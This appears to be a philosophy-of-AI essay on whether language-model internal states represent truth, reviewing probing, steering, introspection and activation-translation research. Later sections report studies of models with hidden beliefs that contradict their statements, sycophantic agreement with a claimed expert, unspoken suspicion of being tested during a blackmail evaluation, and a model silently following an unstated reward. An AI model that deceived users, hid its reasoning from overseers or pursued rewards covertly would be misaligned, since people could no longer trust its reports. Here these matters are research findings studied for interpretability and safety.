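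The model's successes can't settle the dispute by themselves. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world without its states being directed at the world, at least where the competence is understanding. For example, a model that closely followed expert opinion on bridges would usually be right about bridges.

### Rewards that no rater decides

Developers can also train models on rewards that don't depend on a person's judgement of each answer. For example, a computer can run a program against tests or check each step of a formal proof. If a state persists because it led to such rewards, the opinions of raters can't explain why it persists.

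Computer-checked rewards therefore count against the view that post-training always pushes a model's states towards representing human beliefs, but they don't show that the states represent the world. A program can pass its tests and still fail at its job, so training might select a state because it tracks whether the program will pass rather than whether it works. Similarly, a proof checker examines only formal statements. People also write the tests, and most of the model's states may come from its pre-training on human text.

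An experiment could separate human opinion from the facts. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that he knows is a losing one, then offers a switch. Many people think switching makes no difference, but in simulations it wins two-thirds of the time. Researchers could collect puzzles like this one, along with puzzles that most people get right. They would then train two copies of the same pre-trained model, using ordinary raters' judgements to reward one and simulation results to reward the other, and test both on new puzzles that most people get wrong.

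The researchers would need to look at an internal state as well as the answers. If a probe found a state that followed the popular answer in the first copy and the correct answer in the second, and changing the state changed each copy's answer, that would be good evidence that the training signal determines what the state follows. If the state followed the correct answer in both copies, and only its effect on the output differed, then the raters would have changed how the model used the state but not what the state followed.

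Even a clear result would leave part of the dispute open, because on the puzzles that most people get right, the facts and popular opinion would have explained the first copy's rewards equally well. A deflationist like Egan would say we may then choose whichever description suits our purpose. A realist needs a reason to prefer one, or must accept that it is indeterminate whether the content concerns the facts or popular opinion.

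Robots offer a more direct connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that take in images and language and control a robot's movements, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. They argue that training keeps some of these models' states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result in the world. This is convincing when the reward depends on the result, such as whether a cup ended up on the shelf. When a model learns by imitating recorded movements, the training signal measures how closely its movements match the recording, so a critic can say that its states are about what the demonstrator did.

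### What the whole model represents

Two other philosophers seem to think the content concerns text, but they mainly discuss the model as a whole, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to its internal states.

Klein's claim that language models are models of their training text allows their states to represent more than text. Klein says near the beginning of the paper that language models represent the world, and that they must in some sense represent facts about language. The argument is about the format of their representations. Klein thinks that a transformer's residual stream supports lists at best, which put items in a single order. Human language is supposed to need richer formats with branches, like a diagram of a sentence's grammar. If so, language models and people work differently, but two systems can represent the same city in different formats. Klein archived the paper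 as an unfinished draft in August 2025, but stands by its general argument.

Ruyant treats a language model as something people use to draw conclusions, as they might use a map or a scientific model. Such a tool represents whatever it is appropriate to draw conclusions about when using it, and its makers, institutions or established practice settle what is appropriate. If a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant favours the second reading, partly because developers train the models on text, and partly because many tokens are only pieces of words. One tokeniser splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and none of these pieces stands for part of anything in the world. On this view, the model as a whole represents the kinds of text that its makers count as appropriate.

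The point about tokens is strong for the model's inputs and outputs but weaker for the layers between them, where attention can combine the pieces of a word. Ruyant grants that some parts of a model may match the structure of language. In one early model, for instance, particular attention heads followed grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its object. But on Ruyant's account such a match isn't representation, because norms of use determine what a tool represents, and there are no such norms for a direction that nobody knew about until researchers found it.

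The standards developers set for a model's text may also give its internal states content about the world. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text, but denies that tracking the truth is one of a language model's functions. If developers count an answer about Venus as appropriate only when it is true, a model needs information about Venus to produce appropriate answers reliably.

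A court stenographer's job is to record what people say, and the record represents their words, but the stenographer's own mental states may be about more than words. Similarly, a language model as a whole could represent a class of texts while one of its directions represented a city. To find out whether the direction does represent a city, we would have to examine its causes, effects and history.

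## Directions that behave differently in different contexts

Researchers have found many cases where what a direction tracks depends on the surrounding text, though so far we have mostly assumed that it doesn't. A direction that separates true statements from false ones may stop doing so when the statements contain "not", and partway through a conversation it may start to rank false answers above true ones. We can't tell from such a reversal alone whether the model has made a mistake, researchers mislabelled the direction, or the direction's content has changed.

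### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about cities, animals, inventions and other topics. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a separate set of scientific facts, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. New probes, whose training included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, were right about the negated facts only 53 to 60 per cent of the time.

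A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify the negation of every fact it had got right, so it would score about 18 per cent on the negated facts. The real probes scored higher, so negation did affect their readings, but not enough for them to classify negated facts reliably.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found some property that coincides with truth in the training statements. It could be *true and not negated*, *true and commonly believed* or *believed by most Westerners*, for example. More varied statements can rule out some of these properties, but researchers can train only on statements that they can label with confidence, and many properties coincide with truth in those. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, because it trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. But its probes were only 50 to 57 per cent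 accurate, mostly because they had learned to detect negation instead of truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by proposing two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ*G* + τ*pP*,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Along *G*, true statements always come out higher than false ones. Along *P*, they come out higher only if they are affirmative.

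Suppose, using invented values, that *G* is (1, 0) and *P* is (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements would learn roughly their sum, (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation, minus the topic average | Projection onto (1, 2) | Projection onto *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

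The probe is right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one, while *G* works for all four.

In LLaMA3-8B, a classifier built on *G* was right about 94 per cent of simple statements on new topics, and about 75 per cent of statements joined by "and" or "or". It also classified 104 of the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, 49 of which were lies, with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary probe. However, when Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Some directions therefore seem to correlate with truth only within one topic. The number of dimensions is also in dispute, because *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) defends a single truth axis in small language models.

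The simplest explanation of the negation failures is that researchers had mislabelled the direction. They fixed the problem by finding a better direction, and nothing suggests that the first one represented something different whenever a sentence contained "not". Reversals within a conversation are harder to explain.

### Measuring a reversal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They prepared yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Others, such as "Do you experience qualia?", concerned the topic of a particular conversation. (Qualia are the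 felt qualities of experience.)

For each question, they gave the model both answers and recorded the activation at the token "Yes" or "No". This let them compare the factual answer with one the model might never have given. They then trained a logistic probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions. The probe converts its weighted sum into the probability that the answer is factual. The score φ is the sum before this conversion.

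To summarise a set of questions, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, other answer)],

where Σ means adding up over every question *q* in the set. A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

Suppose a set contains two questions about chakras, which are energy centres in the body according to some Indian spiritual traditions. The scores below are invented.

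| | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 5 to −3 even though the factual answer to question 2 still scores higher, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed. If both answers to a question lost two points, the margin would stay the same, because it measures the difference between their scores. Its size also depends on how many questions are in the set, so its sign is easier to interpret than its size.

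### Opposite day

In the simplest experiment, a user tells the model that today is opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow, with scripted replies from the model saying that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The separation between factual and false answers shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for ethical answers in the same way, and it also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent.

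They suspected that the probe had been following the answer the model was supposed to give. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so in ordinary prompts this is also the true answer. To separate the two, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, labelled those answers by the actual facts, and refitted the probe. The new direction had to rank factual answers higher even when the prompt asked for false ones.

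### Chakras and consciousness

They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The refitted probe's margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions throughout both conversations, but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The original probe gave similar results, so the refitting had removed the reversal on opposite day but not in these conversations.

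The model's own answers changed on much the same topics:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret, because people disagree about which answers concerning a model's consciousness are factual.

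Who wrote the conversation makes little difference to the reversal, since the results were similar when Gemma produced its own side of the dialogue about consciousness. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth with the side the model was taking. When a user ended the chakras conversation by revealing that it had been an evaluation, the model criticised its earlier replies, and the margin on chakra questions partly recovered but did not become positive again.

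Openly fictional text had much less effect than the conversations. After the model told a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin on related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that shared its name and became conscious had a somewhat larger effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed weaker reversals than the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

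The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues needed an activation from before the model answered, so they fitted another probe to the token just before the answer, to predict whether "yes" was correct. With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made the model more inclined to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "no" to questions about chakras. But after the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect as it did with no earlier conversation.

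These results come from a small number of conversations. The margin was measured on activations at the answer token, which cannot have caused the answer, and the steering used a different direction at an earlier token. So the experiments show that the refitted direction's relation to the facts changed, but they don't show what the model uses that direction for.

### How much ordinary context matters

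We should want truth probes to be somewhat sensitive to context. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more probable after "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether truth probes respond to this kind of support. On school science questions, one probe of Llama 2 7B gave statements presented alone an average probability of 0.50. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the statement and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

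But irrelevant text also changed this probe's readings. Premises replaced with random characters had about as much effect as the real ones, and unrelated premises had nearly as much. The problem roughly halved when the probe's training data included premises. A change in a truth reading may therefore reflect little more than the presence of extra text, although that wouldn't explain why the margin reversed on chakras but not on general science.

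Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for premises along the probe's direction in Llama 2 13B. When they made a premise look less true, the probe's reading for a statement that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, or something close to it, to carry information from premises to conclusions.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random honest statement above a random dishonest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who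 claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected.

A probe trained on all the data together scored well on every data set, including the one with pretended dishonesty. The labels there are reversed, so a probe that followed plain truth would score near 0. The joint probe must have ranked false statements above true ones in that data set, so its success doesn't show that the model has a general truth direction that the narrower probes missed. A label such as *honest by the standard this prompt sets* seems to fit the probe better than *true*.

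Post-training may also change how well a probe works on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements scored 0.74 on agreement with the supposed expert in the pre-trained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction might therefore be easy for a probe to detect but play no part in how the model answers.

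### Why the same steering has different effects

When steering with a direction is unreliable, we don't always need to revise our account of what the direction represents. Joschka Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering can work on average and still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. It was more reliable when the differences between training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that a single direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

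Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute the problem to overlap between directions. When two directions are not at right angles, pushing along one also pushes along the other. This sideways push may help or hinder the intended change, depending on the text. They argue that researchers can estimate the size of the push in advance but not whether it will help, and they found the expected pattern in tests with 100 concepts. On this account, the same vector could succeed on one prompt and fail on another even if every direction kept its content.

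Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a simple formula for how steering and context combine. It concerns the odds that the model is acting on some concept, such as a selfish persona:

log odds = starting value + evidence in the prompt + effect of steering.

Suppose, for illustration, that steering adds 2 to the log odds of a behaviour. If the log odds were −6, the probability rises from about 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, a change too small to notice. If examples in the prompt had already raised the log odds to −1, the same steering raises the probability from 27 to 73 per cent. Given the strength of the steering and the number of examples, the formula predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.98 on settings that the researchers had held back.

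The formula explains why a vector may have almost no effect in one prompt and a large effect in another. It can't explain the steering result for chakras, because under the formula a vector that makes "yes" more likely in one context should never make it less likely in another. Either the sideways effects must have outweighed the intended one, or later layers must have responded to the direction differently in that case.

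### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for negations, rewordings and combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: we can read it in the same way across subjects.
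- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

A state can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that no single one is enough. A forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can predict them accurately by reversing whatever the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or act on them. Similarly, a probe can make accurate predictions from a model's internal states even if those predictions are not beliefs of the model and play no part in what it does.

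The first truth probes failed on coherence because they couldn't handle "not". The refitted Gemma probe raises a problem about uniformity. After the chakras conversation, factual answers score higher along the same direction for questions about physics but lower for questions about chakras. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a model that stores truth along a single dimension but reverses the direction for some subjects. They count this as a failure of uniformity because we would have to decode the state differently for those subjects.

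But people can be right about physics and wrong about chakras and still have uniform beliefs. The chakra result violates uniformity only if a high projection no longer means *true*. Otherwise, the model has some false beliefs, or something like them. So we can't use the uniformity requirement to tell which has happened until we know what the direction represents after the conversation.

### Five readings of a reversal

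A projection can change because the thing it represents has changed. In Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, Llama 3.1 8B's activations moved through a space of emotions from one sentence of a story to the next, as they should if they represent the story's mood. The chakra result is puzzling because the facts about chakras didn't change during the conversation. It has at least five possible explanations.

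The probe may have been mislabelled from the start, tracking something that coincides with truth in ordinary prompts but not in this conversation. This happened with negation and with the first probe on opposite day. Refitting ruled out that the probe tracks *the answer I am supposed to give*, but not, for example, that it tracks *the answer a sensible assistant would accept*. Any of the positions can accept this explanation, but it suits realists especially well, because they think there is a fact about what the probe tracks and a label can get it wrong. A deflationist would say that the label fitted too few cases to be useful.

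Alternatively, the direction's content may still be *this answer is true*, in which case the model now misrepresents the facts about chakras. A realist who thinks training selected the direction for tracking truth should favour this reading. It fits the model's answers about chakras, which were all wrong. It fits the two-sided argument badly, because the margin followed whichever side the model was taking. On this reading, the model changed its mind each time it switched sides, which people arguing both sides of a debate don't usually do.

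A third possibility is that the state's content stays the same but concerns a role, such as *this is true according to the character now speaking*. The state would then be correct throughout. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the changes as role play rather than as changes in what the model believes. The role reading also explains the exceptions, since someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, a storyteller needn't believe the story, and a mystic can accept that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

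Realists can give a plausible account of how this content arose. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes how a simple model can learn to separate true from false text along a line. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so registering whether the text so far is true helps the model adjust how much its predictions rely on what it has learned. If large models developed their truth directions for this reason, training selected those directions for tracking the kind of text or speaker as much as for tracking the facts. Deflationists can use the same label as a gloss when explaining role play.

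The role reading can fit almost any result, because we can say that the character believes whichever answer scores highest. We can test the reading only if we specify what the character believes before looking at the projections.

The representation of truth may also have moved to another direction, which the old probe would not measure. Pluralists about vehicles expect one content to have several vehicles, and realists can accept this too. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* offers some evidence that contexts move representations in an orderly way. Across six families of models, the way representations moved in one model helped to predict how they moved in others. But the old direction still worked for general facts after the chakras conversation, so the representation of truth would have had to move for only some topics.

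Finally, what the direction represents may depend on the context. The same vector would represent truth in an ordinary prompt and something else, perhaps even falsehood, when the model discusses chakras as a mystic. Content pluralists favour this reading. Their best evidence that the direction has a different function in the mystic context is the reversed steering, which suggests that the later layers responded differently to the same intervention.

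An eliminativist can describe the change without assigning the direction a content. The conversation changed how the projection depends on the question and answer, and may have changed how the output depends on the projection. Some of the readings can be restated in these causal terms. For instance, if truth is now represented along another direction, then that direction now mediates the answers. But if two readings agree about every cause and effect and differ only over whether the state is mistaken about chakras or correct about a character, the eliminativist concludes that there is nothing left to discover. A realist can reply that the direction's history in training might still favour one of the two readings.

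### Experiments that would separate the readings

The table lists an experiment for each pair of readings. No single experiment is decisive, because a model could have one direction for a character's opinions and another for the facts.

| Rival readings | Experiment | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled probe or error | Write short prompts in which truth and the suspected property differ | Yes for negation and expected answers, but not for most other properties |
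| Mislabelled probe or role | Specify what several new characters believe, then test the probe on each | Partly, in the two-sided argument |
| Mislabelled probe or moved truth | Fit a probe after the conversation, then test it in ordinary prompts | No |
| Mislabelled probe or changed content | In ordinary prompts, shift a premise along the direction and look for effects on what follows from it | Partly, by Schouten and colleagues |
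| Error or role | Ask the model to drop the role and see whether the margin recovers at once | Partly, with the turn of self-criticism |
| Error or moved truth | Refit the probe after the conversation and look for the factual answers | Not for chakras or consciousness |
| Error or changed content | Steer along the probe's direction before and after the conversation | Only with a related direction |
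| Role or moved truth | During the role play, look for a second direction that follows the facts | Only for characters in stories |
| Role or changed content | Check whether steering always favours what the character believes | Only with a related direction |
| Moved truth or changed content | Erase the old direction after the conversation and see whether the answers change | No |

Refitting the probe is probably the easiest of these experiments, but a probe could memorise the answers to a few dozen chakra questions, so researchers would have to train it on several strange conversations and test it on another. If the new direction were nearly opposite to the old one, the information would still lie along the same line, with its sign reversed. If the two directions were at right angles, the model would seem to represent truth along a different direction in these conversations. If researchers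 found no probe that could recover the factual answers, that would be evidence of an error, although a better probe might still recover them.

There is some evidence that a model can keep track of two points of view. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who gave models short stories in which a character's belief might be false. Linear probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true in the story, and steering along the directions the probes found improved the models' performance on tasks about other people's beliefs. If Gemma likewise still represented the facts about chakras while it played a mystic, the role reading and the idea of a second truth direction could both be right.

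Tests of the role reading also need independent evidence of what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) produced 13 models whose hidden beliefs contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Two kinds of activation probe did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of their prompts. A judge that read the reasoning was still 82 per cent accurate, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that appeared in it. The probes' failure is hard to explain as an error by the models, because the hidden beliefs were known in advance. Either the probes were detecting something other than belief, or training had moved the relevant information to where they could not detect it.

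General facts kept their positive margin in the same conversation, which rules out the simplest version of changed content, on which the direction reverses for everything the model says after a certain point. A pluralist could say that the regime is a question about chakras within a conversation about chakras, since we can identify such questions without knowing which ones reversed. Researchers could choose questions about yoga, acupuncture, anatomy and astronomy in advance, and ask people what the mystic in the conversation would say about each. The role reading would gain support if people's answers predicted the reversals better than similarity of topic did.

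The most useful experiment would intervene on the refitted direction. Because this direction describes activations at the answer token, the intervention could only affect what the model says after its answer. Researchers could make the model begin with "Yes, chakras store energy", shift the activation at "Yes" along the direction, and see whether the model goes on to defend the claim or withdraw it. They would need to do this with and without the earlier conversation, and check that the shift has no effect on unrelated claims.

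If raising the projection made the model defend the claim both before and after the conversation, the later layers would be using the direction in the same way each time. That would suggest that the model was making an error or playing a role, rather than that the direction's content had changed. Which of the two it was would depend on whether training selected the direction for tracking the facts or the speaker. If raising the projection made the model defend the claim before the conversation and withdraw it afterwards, a realist would find it hard to maintain that the direction had always meant *true*. If it made no difference either time, the probe would have found a direction that the model doesn't use, and we would learn little from the reversal about what the model represents.

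## What each view must explain about model behaviour

Philosophers posit content to explain what a system does, so each of the four positions has to account for the behaviour of language models. Four experimental results are especially demanding:

- Models confuse whether an argument is logical with whether its conclusion is believable.
- They sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations.
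- They settle on a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.
- A second model can translate their activations into English, and editing the English can change what they do.

### Logic and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided there are some canines, but its conclusion is false. People and language models often wrongly judge arguments like this invalid.

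Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, wrote 1,280 arguments of this form, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and asked ten models which were valid. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without any written reasoning, was right this often:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
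| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

A believable conclusion made the model 39.1 points more accurate on valid arguments and 30.5 points less accurate on invalid ones. The average of the two, 34.8 points, is the content effect.

Their validity vector is the difference between the model's average activations just before it answered "valid" and just before it answered "invalid". They computed a plausibility vector the same way, from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. In the two models they studied most closely, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated judgements was only −0.17 to 0.13. In some late layers, steering with the plausibility vector reversed many of the models' validity judgements, and steering with the validity vector likewise reversed plausibility judgements.

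Overlap between the vectors could produce the bias. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving an activation 5 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the vectors were more similar. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell to 9.6 points when it reasoned step by step before answering, and across the models such reasoning did not significantly change how similar the vectors were.

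An eliminativist can explain the bias well by saying that a believable conclusion moves the activation along one direction, and therefore along the other, which changes the answer. A realist would add that when the model rejects the argument about cats, an internal state misrepresents it as invalid. This claim holds only if training selected the state for tracking validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. If so, training may have selected the state for tracking something vaguer, such as *this is a good argument*, and it is less clear that the state misrepresents the argument.

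The vectors might also concern the model's answer rather than the argument. "Valid" and "true" are words of approval, and steering worked only in late layers, where the model may already be selecting output words. The vectors' low similarity to a vector for "harmless", another favourable word, is some evidence against this.

If the model has an accurate validity state that plausibility distorts, removing the distortion should make it better at logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to remove it by adding the difference between the average activations for the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect to 7.2 points, so mistakes depended less on plausibility, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. They report that accuracy also improved in Qwen3-14B, so it is still unclear whether the realist's prediction holds.

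A deflationist can describe the state as representing *valid* when assessing the model's logic and *seems right* when explaining its bias. A pluralist might say the state has both contents, but would have to show that one part of the model uses it to represent *valid* and another uses it to represent *seems right*.

### Reporting an injected concept

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced an experiment in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. They tell the model they may have done this and ask whether it detects an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms.

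*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment with 500 concepts, mostly on Gemma 3 27B.

| Version of the model | Steering strength | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | Up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Chat version | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat version | 4 | About 39% | 0% |
| Chat version without its refusal direction | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pre-trained model's output reported a detected thought about as often without an injection as with one, so the model detected nothing. At injection strength 2, the chat version detected and named the concept in 4.6 per cent of trials, and removing the refusal direction raised the rate to 24.1 per cent.

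Detection is more surprising than naming, since adding a vector for bread naturally makes the word "bread" more likely. Steering may simply push the model towards "yes". In a different model, Godet found that injection raised the odds of "yes" about as much when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was about the injection. But a push towards "yes" can't fully explain Gemma's results. For 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when researchers added the difference between the two vectors and when they added its exact opposite. If a single direction produced "yes", adding the opposite vector would make "yes" less likely.

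The researchers traced detection to a group of features that normally promote the answer "no". An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and these features suppress the "no" features. When they reset the "no" features to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

This causal account suits an eliminativist, because it explains the reports without anything in the model being about an injection. Training history is a problem for a realist who says the model represents *my activations have been disturbed*. In another model, detection without false alarms first appeared when developers trained the model to prefer some answers to others, and researchers could reproduce the effect with preference data on any of several subjects. Training therefore doesn't seem to have selected the "no" features for detecting injections,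 and the ability looks like a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. A realist could suggest a broader function, such as registering that an internal state doesn't fit the text, but would need evidence that this helped the model during training.

The researchers later trained a single vector, added on every run, to make the model's reports accurate. It raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 concepts not used in training, still with no false alarms. The model might now count as representing injections under a theory that ties content to selection, although the vector mostly amplified mechanisms the model already had.

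A deflationist can describe the model as "noticing a thought", but this could mislead readers into thinking that the model can report its ordinary internal states. For a pluralist, the interesting finding is that detection and naming depend on largely different mechanisms. When the researchers began the model's reply with a report of an injection, the model named the concept 57.7 per cent of the time. Resetting the "no" features lowered this only to 46.2 per cent, a much smaller drop than for detection. A pluralist could say that the injected vector represents bread for the mechanism that names it, and *something is unusual* for the mechanism that detects it. But the second content needs a function, and the pluralist has as much difficulty finding one as the realist does.

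### Planning a rhyme

Circuit tracing replaces parts of a model with simpler components, only a few of which are active at once, and maps how they affect one another. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues used it to find the rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. In a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", one of these features was for "rabbit".

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of a model, one that turns an activation into a short text and one that turns the text back into an activation. The text for the activation at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit. They edited this text, replacing the rabbit, habit and carrots with a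 mouse, a house and cheese. They then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference, only at that line break.

Without steering, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". With steering, one completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". We'd expect the change from "starving" to "ferocious" if the planned ending also shapes the words before it, but a single example is weak evidence. A model that only looked up stored couplets would be unlikely to produce these endings.

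The state at the line break might be a forecast, *this line will end with "rabbit"*, or an instruction, *end this line with "rabbit"*. A forecast would be false if the line ended with another word, whereas an instruction would not have been carried out. A realist who relies on Yetman's conditions would have to extend them to cover instructions.

We could test whether the state is an instruction or only a forecast by forcing the second line to begin with words that lead away from "rabbit". If it is an instruction, the words the model writes next should lead back to the same rhyme, whereas if it is only a forecast, the forced words should change the state.

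An eliminativist can say that the state makes the line more likely to end with "rabbit", however it does so. A deflationist treats "plan" as a useful label for explaining how the model writes verse. Pluralists can accept both forecasts and instructions as kinds of content, and one state might be both, just as "We leave at six" can both inform a family about the trip and tell them to be ready.

### Translating activations into text

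In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model describes an activation in text, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from that text. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Training mainly rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse. The ordinary meaning of the text therefore seems to carry most of the information.

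The translations still contain many falsehoods. One translation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage didn't mention. The translations were more reliable on broad themes than on details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Researchers can use these translations to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. A response counted if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a translation that referred to testing. The researchers had no independent way to check what the model took its situation to be. But the signs became more frequent when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, and less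 frequent when they steered it away. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the translations flagged, so the method clearly misses cases.

A better test of content uses a prompt that asks for an odd number but mentions that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without referring to the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect.

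Of the four results, this one best supports realism, because the effect makes sense given the contents. If a system represents even numbers as earning a penalty, and it tends to avoid penalties, it will choose an odd number. An eliminativist can reply that the second copy has learned which activations go with which texts, and that these activations have the observed effects. This explains the result after the fact, but to predict the effect of a new edit, the eliminativist would probably read the sentence and ask what a system that took it to be true would do. Someone who calls this a useful shortcut has moved close to deflationism.

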